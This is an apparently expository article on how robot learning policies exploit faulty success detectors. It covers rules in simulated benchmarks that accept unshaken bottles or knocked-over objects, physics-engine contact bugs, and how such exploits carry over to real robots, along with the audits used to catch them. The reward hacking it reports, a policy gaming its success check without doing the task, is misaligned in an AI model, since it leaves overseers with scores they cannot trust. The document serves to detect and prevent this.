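Before training, the team can set up 20 scenes that are easy to recreate, ten successes and ten near-misses, and record the detector's answers. Repeating them takes a few minutes and reveals large faults. It can't replace an audit, because a detector that is wrong 10% of the time would still get all 20 right in about one case in eight. Certain changes call for further checks before training continues:

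| Change | What to do first | When to run a full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting or camera position | Repeat the 20 scenes, and compare two photographs of an untouched bin | If any answer changes, or the untouched bin counts as a success |
| Fingers, pads or gripper | Close the empty gripper 20 times and compare the readings with the threshold | If any reading comes near the threshold |
| New objects | Place each object in the gripper by hand several times | If the detector rejects any object repeatedly |
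| Retrained detector or new threshold | Run it on all the episodes that people have already labelled | Always, on new episodes |
| Much-improved policy | Watch the 20 accepted episodes with the highest scores | Always, since the policy now fails in different ways |

Even if nothing changes, people should regularly label a random sample of accepted episodes. Labeling 100 a day takes less than ten minutes at five seconds each. This is fewer than the 300 needed to put a 1% bound on the errors, but enough to notice a sharp rise. If 2% of accepted episodes were failures at the start and that rate hasn't changed, a sample of 100 would contain six or more failures only about 1.5% of the time, so six is a reasonable point at which to pause training and label more.

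The team should also pause training if the detector's success rate rises while the second sensor's stays level, or if the robot reports hundreds of successful picks but the bin is still full. If episodes suddenly get shorter, the team should check the videos, though this often means the robot has learned to do the task faster. HIL-SERL's policies, for example, averaged 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies that only imitated people.

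These checks are needed even when the success rate is rising and people have confirmed it, as the wrong-drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues showed. A few test attempts can also miss a policy that fools its detector. *PAKT* evaluates its policies with five attempts at a time during training, and a policy that fools the detector in 20% of attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of not fooling it in any of the five.

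After pausing training, the team can run a saved copy of an earlier policy to check whether the physical setup or the current policy caused the problem. If the detector now accepts more of the earlier policy's failures too, the likely cause is a change in the lighting, gripper or camera. If it accepts more failures only from the current policy, training has probably shifted that policy's behaviour. In both cases, the team should correct the detector, recalculate the stored rewards and restart training from the last policy saved before the detector began accepting more failures.

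## What exploits found in simulation show about physical robots

Most of the well-known cases of a policy exploiting its reward come from simulation. In a DeepMind project from 2017, a simulated arm was supposed to stack one Lego brick on another. Part of its reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, so the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of stacking it. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game from 2019, simulated players learned to use flaws in the contact physics to get ramps out of the playing area.

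A real arm with the same reward could also flip a brick, but the ramp trick would fail outside the simulator. A simulated exploit's relevance to physical robots therefore depends on whether it relies on the success rule, the simulator's physics or the camera's view.

### Exact positions, wrong rules

A simulator-state checker judges success from exact object positions in the simulator. This avoids sensor error, but the checker's rule can still be wrong. A physical detector can fail even when its rule is sensible, because its sensor reading may be wrong. For example, QT-Opt's image test checks for a fallen object, but a dropped button may change too few pixels for the test to detect it.

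The November 2026 audit *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* searched three simulated benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing policies, for wrong rules for judging success. For each of 142 tasks, a language model listed what the instruction requires and what the checker's code accepts. Where the two differed, the model proposed a scene that the checker might misjudge and wrote a short program to create it, using the robot's own movements where possible. The unmodified checker then judged the scene, and a second model judged pictures of it without seeing the code. This cost 78 cents and took 18 minutes per task.

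The first model proposed 568 scenes, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After the picture review and the removal of duplicates, 61 separate faults remained across 49 tasks. Forty of the faults produce false accepts and 21 produce false rejects.

In one task, the robot must shake a bottle, but the rule counts a success once the bottle is 3 cm off the table, whether or not the robot has shaken it. In another, the robot must pick up two bottles, one with each arm. The rule also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table, which the instruction doesn't mention, so it rejects a correct pick-up anywhere else. RoboTwin 2.0, one of the three benchmarks, tests every scene with a scripted demonstration before using it. The script does the task in the intended way, so it exposes neither fault.

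The number of faults doesn't show how often policies run into them. The team therefore corrected the rules and used both versions to score the same episodes from published policies. Each range covers the policies tested on that benchmark:

| Benchmark | Faults that accept failures | Faults that reject successes | Recorded successes overturned | Recorded failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
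| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | 3.3–10.2% | 0–3.9% |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | 0–12.5% | 0–2.2% |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | 0% | 1.0–13.0% |

The RoboTwin figures cover all 50 of its tasks. For the other two benchmarks, the team rescored only tasks with known faults, so the rates across each full benchmark are probably lower.

On RoboTwin, correcting the success rules lowered π0.5's measured success rate from 46.2% to 42.3%. If the corrected rules are right, the original ones accepted about 8% of its real failures and rejected about 2% of its real successes. MT-Opt's image classifier, which judged physical robots, wrongly accepted at most 2% of the failures recorded for any task. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it shows that access to exact positions in a simulator doesn't guarantee a more accurate detector.

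Such error rates are rarely available. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and observed that papers report a method's error rate far less often than the success rate measured with it.

Fifteen of RoboTwin's 31 faults come from rules that read the last command sent to the gripper instead of the state of its fingers. In one test, the gripper was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm up when the rule recorded that the robot had placed it on a stand. The software had just sent the command to open, and the fingers had not yet moved. In another, a cup stood correctly on its coaster and the arm had moved away, but the rule kept recording a failure because the gripper command was 0.7 and the threshold for "open" was 0.8.

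A team that copied this rule to hardware would copy the fault, since real fingers also take time to open.

The audit team let ten episodes continue after the checker had recorded a success while the gripper still held the object. In all ten, the object ended up in the right place, so the fault does little harm when scoring a policy that goes on to release the object. It could do more harm in training, because the episode would end with full reward before the release, and the policy would never have to learn to let go.

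The audit did not train any policy against the faulty rules, but *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found an already trained policy that benefited from one. The paper studied ways to speed up a policy by approximating its calculations. An approximation shouldn't make a policy more skilful, yet some of the faster versions succeeded more often than the original. The team inspected seven benchmarks for the cause and found 22 bugs and four design weaknesses.

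One RoboTwin task is to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. In one episode, the faster policy knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it. The bottle rolled into the region that the checker accepts, and the checker recorded a success. The team then added a requirement that the gripper be above the bin shortly before the bottle falls. The faster policy's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's stayed at 24%.

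This false accept depends only on the rule, so it would also occur on hardware. A real arm can knock over a bottle, and a scale under a real bin would register the weight. Neither policy had trained on this checker's output, so the episode shows only that the rule could be exploited. In the flipped Lego brick case, a policy did learn to exploit a flaw of this kind during training.

Even a correct success rule may not test the skill that people infer from the score. For *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (June 2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues built a small network that could not read instructions and was given only a code for each task. On LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, it succeeded in 92% to 100% of episodes, within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four groups of tasks. A policy can therefore pass LIBERO's checkers without understanding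 language. The same would be true of success checks on a physical robot that always received the same few instructions.

The small network averaged only 60% on RoboTwin, but its results varied widely between tasks, with 100% on shaking a bottle and 6% on moving a stapler onto a pad. The audit found that the shaking rule doesn't test for shaking, and that the stapler rule rejects a stapler that lies on the pad but is turned by 5 degrees. For another policy, Evo-1, the original stapler rule recorded no successes, while the corrected rule accepted most episodes. The faults may also explain part of the small network's results, but confirming this would require rescoring its episodes with the corrected rules.

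Jiang and colleagues also used published scores to calculate how many claimed records were too large to be due to chance. On LIBERO, they could show this for only 19.8% of them. They assumed the checkers' verdicts were correct, so errors in the checkers' rules would add to the uncertainty.

### Contacts that only a simulator allows

A simulator calculates physics in short steps, and its engine has to decide at every step which objects are touching. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced one way in which this goes wrong. A policy places a can in a basket and lets go. The engine then wrongly calculates that the can and the basket wall overlap by about 2 cm, and it pushes them apart within a single step of 4 milliseconds:

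0.0215 m ÷ 0.004 s ≈ 5.4 metres per second

The can flies out of the basket, and the checker records a failure.

The cause is a constant in PhysX, the engine that RoboTwin uses. To find the distance between two objects, the engine works with triangles, and it treats a triangle as a line if

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.19 \times 10^{-7}$$

Here ab and ac are two sides of the triangle in metres, and the length of their cross product is twice the triangle's area. For a right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm, the left-hand side is (0.018 × 0.018)² ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so the engine wrongly discards the triangle. Thin basket walls are made of pieces about this small. With a constant of 2⁻⁴⁶, all 20 false contacts the team had traced disappeared, and four real ones remained. The policy LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on five container tasks, compared with 89 before.

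These events changed results in both directions. In a larger set of episodes from the original engine, they occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's failures on the five tasks and in 19 of its successes. When the team replayed the same commands with a limit on how fast the engine could push the object away, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures. The same limit changed none of 133 episodes without such an event.

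A policy would find it hard to learn where a flying can will land, but it could more easily exploit objects that stick to an open gripper. Zhou and colleagues found this sticking in a benchmark called RoboLab, where in one episode a power drill hung from a single finger of a fully open gripper. An automatic rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, and the team checked 20 of those by eye. In 10 of them, the object stuck to the fingers or passed through them. Removing the flagged episodes raised the policies' success rates slightly, so the policies had not come to depend on this. But a policy trained in RoboLab with a reward for lifting could learn to lift without gripping, and that behaviour would get no reward on a real arm.

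In RoboTwin's bell task, the robot has to press a bell, and the checker accepts any contact the simulator's engine reports. With the usual settings, the engine can report contact between objects that are up to 2 cm apart. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* corrected the rule to require a real touch. The success rate of the policy X-VLA then fell from 95% to 20%, and π0.5's fell to zero. LingBot-VA kept all its successes because it did touch the bell. On a physical robot, a microphone would avoid this error because a real bell stays silent if nothing touches it. A rule that only required the gripper to be within 2 cm of the bell would reproduce the error.

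*IndustReal* (2023), a project on assembling parts, describes how a policy in training can exploit inaccurately simulated collisions to raise its reward, and why such a policy is unlikely to work on a real robot. In a peg-insertion task, the team measured how deeply the simulated parts overlapped. They ignored the reward from any episode in which the overlap exceeded 1 mm and weighted the other rewards by the depth of the overlap. Of the policies compared, the one trained this way was best at both avoiding overlaps and learning the task.

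Unrealistic object masses can have a similar effect without any impossible contact. RoboTwin's hammer weighs 1 gram, while a real one weighs about 600. When Chen and colleagues corrected the mass, the original policy's success rate at hitting a block with the hammer fell from 79% to 27%. In a task with a desk fan, one of the faster versions had succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 40% for the original policy. With a realistic fan mass, its success rate fell to 33%, below the original's 38%. These drops are partly due to the policies having been trained with the light objects. Training with the heavier fan raised the original policy's success rate from 38% to 53%.

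The claim that physics exploits should vanish on hardware is inferred, not measured directly, but the inference is very strong because a real can doesn't leap out of a basket. The closest measurements compare how policies rank in simulation and on real robots. The repaired engine ranked five policies in the same order as tests on a real robot, while the original engine put a different policy first. On RoboDojo, where eight policies had been tested on real robots, removing episodes with physics exploits didn't change the order of any pair. Although an exploit should stop working on hardware, the robot is still left with a policy that spent its training learning a useless trick.

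### What the camera sees

An exploit that depends on a camera's view can transfer to a physical robot because a real camera at the same angle records much the same picture. Luo and colleagues' wrong-drawer policies learned their mistake from simulated images and repeated it on a real arm.

A team can test exploits of this kind, and those that depend on a bad rule, before training on hardware. Someone can lift the bottle without shaking it, roll it into the bin, or hold the empty gripper between the bottle and the camera, then check what the detector records. Each test takes about a minute. If the detector records a failure, that particular exploit would earn no reward in this set-up.

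Physical sensors also have faults that most simulators leave out. Glare can hide an object, fingertips wear down and readings drift. James and colleagues' hand, for example, became less accurate at recognising objects by touch, but this was sensor error, not exploitation. A policy can't control sunlight, but it might learn to hold a shiny object at an angle where a lamp's reflection causes the classifier to make a mistake.

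Hardware is also less repeatable than simulation. When Zhou and colleagues replayed 400 simulated LIBERO episodes, every recorded number matched. An exploit that works once in a simulator can therefore work every time the policy repeats the same movements from the same starting position. A real bottle that the arm knocks off a table will roll differently each time. If it lands in the bin in one attempt out of five, the exploit earns, on average, a fifth of what a reliable grasp would. This variation probably protects real robots from exploits that need precision, but not from easy ones such as pinching the rim of a bin.

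Real arms also carry out the same kind of commands differently from simulated ones. In one two-armed task, Chen and colleagues measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The commands from two faster policies had 1.45 and 2.16 times as much jerk as the original policy's. The resulting movements had slightly less jerk than the original's in simulation (0.94 and 0.92 times) but more on the real robot (1.35 and 1.43 times). The simulator adjusts the timing of each movement, which may be why the extra jerk disappeared there. An exploit that relied on this smoothing might fail on a real arm.

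### How far a policy can search

While developing QT-Opt, Kalashnikov and colleagues ran up to 1,000 simulated robots at once, compared with seven real ones, and could finish a large experiment in a few hours. In simulation, an older grasping method improved when it learned from more robots, succeeding in 55% of attempts with 60 robots, 71% with 280 and 85% with 1,000. The team counted successful grasps rather than exploits, so it is an inference that more robots also find more exploits.

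Suppose a policy finds an exploit once in 100,000 attempts, and every robot makes 3,300 attempts a day, the rate of the MT-Opt fleet. A thousand virtual robots would find it about 33 times a day, while seven real robots would find it about once every four days.

But the larger search also produces more real successes, so the exploit is no more common relative to them. The extra attempts matter most when the exploit yields more reward than the task or when the policy hardly ever succeeds, as at the start of training from random movements. A policy can exploit a failure it already makes often, such as opening the wrong drawer, without a huge search.

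So the starting behaviour may protect real robots more than the small number of attempts does. Training on hardware usually begins with demonstrations or a scripted routine because random movements succeed too rarely. For QT-Opt, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested in simulation how such a start affects learning. They compared data from a scripted routine with data from a half-trained policy, both of which grasped something about 30% of the time:

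| Training data | Grasp success after training |
|---|---|
| 300,000 steps from the scripted routine | 20% |
| 300,000 steps from the half-trained policy | 37% |
| 150,000 steps from each | 86% |

The scripted routine tried only a narrow range of movements, so a policy that learned from it alone saw too few alternatives to learn the task well. Such a policy would presumably also find fewer exploits. This protection fades as training continues. In the later stages, QT-Opt's robots chose a random action 20% of the time to discover new behaviour.

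Limits on movement rule out some exploits. The QT-Opt software kept each arm inside a fixed space so that it would not hit its surroundings, and an arm that can't leave the space above its bin can't press on the table or turn the camera. A policy could still exploit anything inside that space. The limits also measurably reduced performance, because small round objects sometimes rolled into corners that the gripper could not reach.

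People nearby can also stop a run, although QT-Opt's robots worked unattended at night and on weekends. Someone in the room would soon notice bottles rolling across the floor. They would be less likely to notice that the robot was lifting each bottle without shaking it, unless they knew the task and watched the whole attempt. The QT-Opt team did not measure how many exploits the movement limits or the staff prevented, so it is plausible but untested that these safeguards help.
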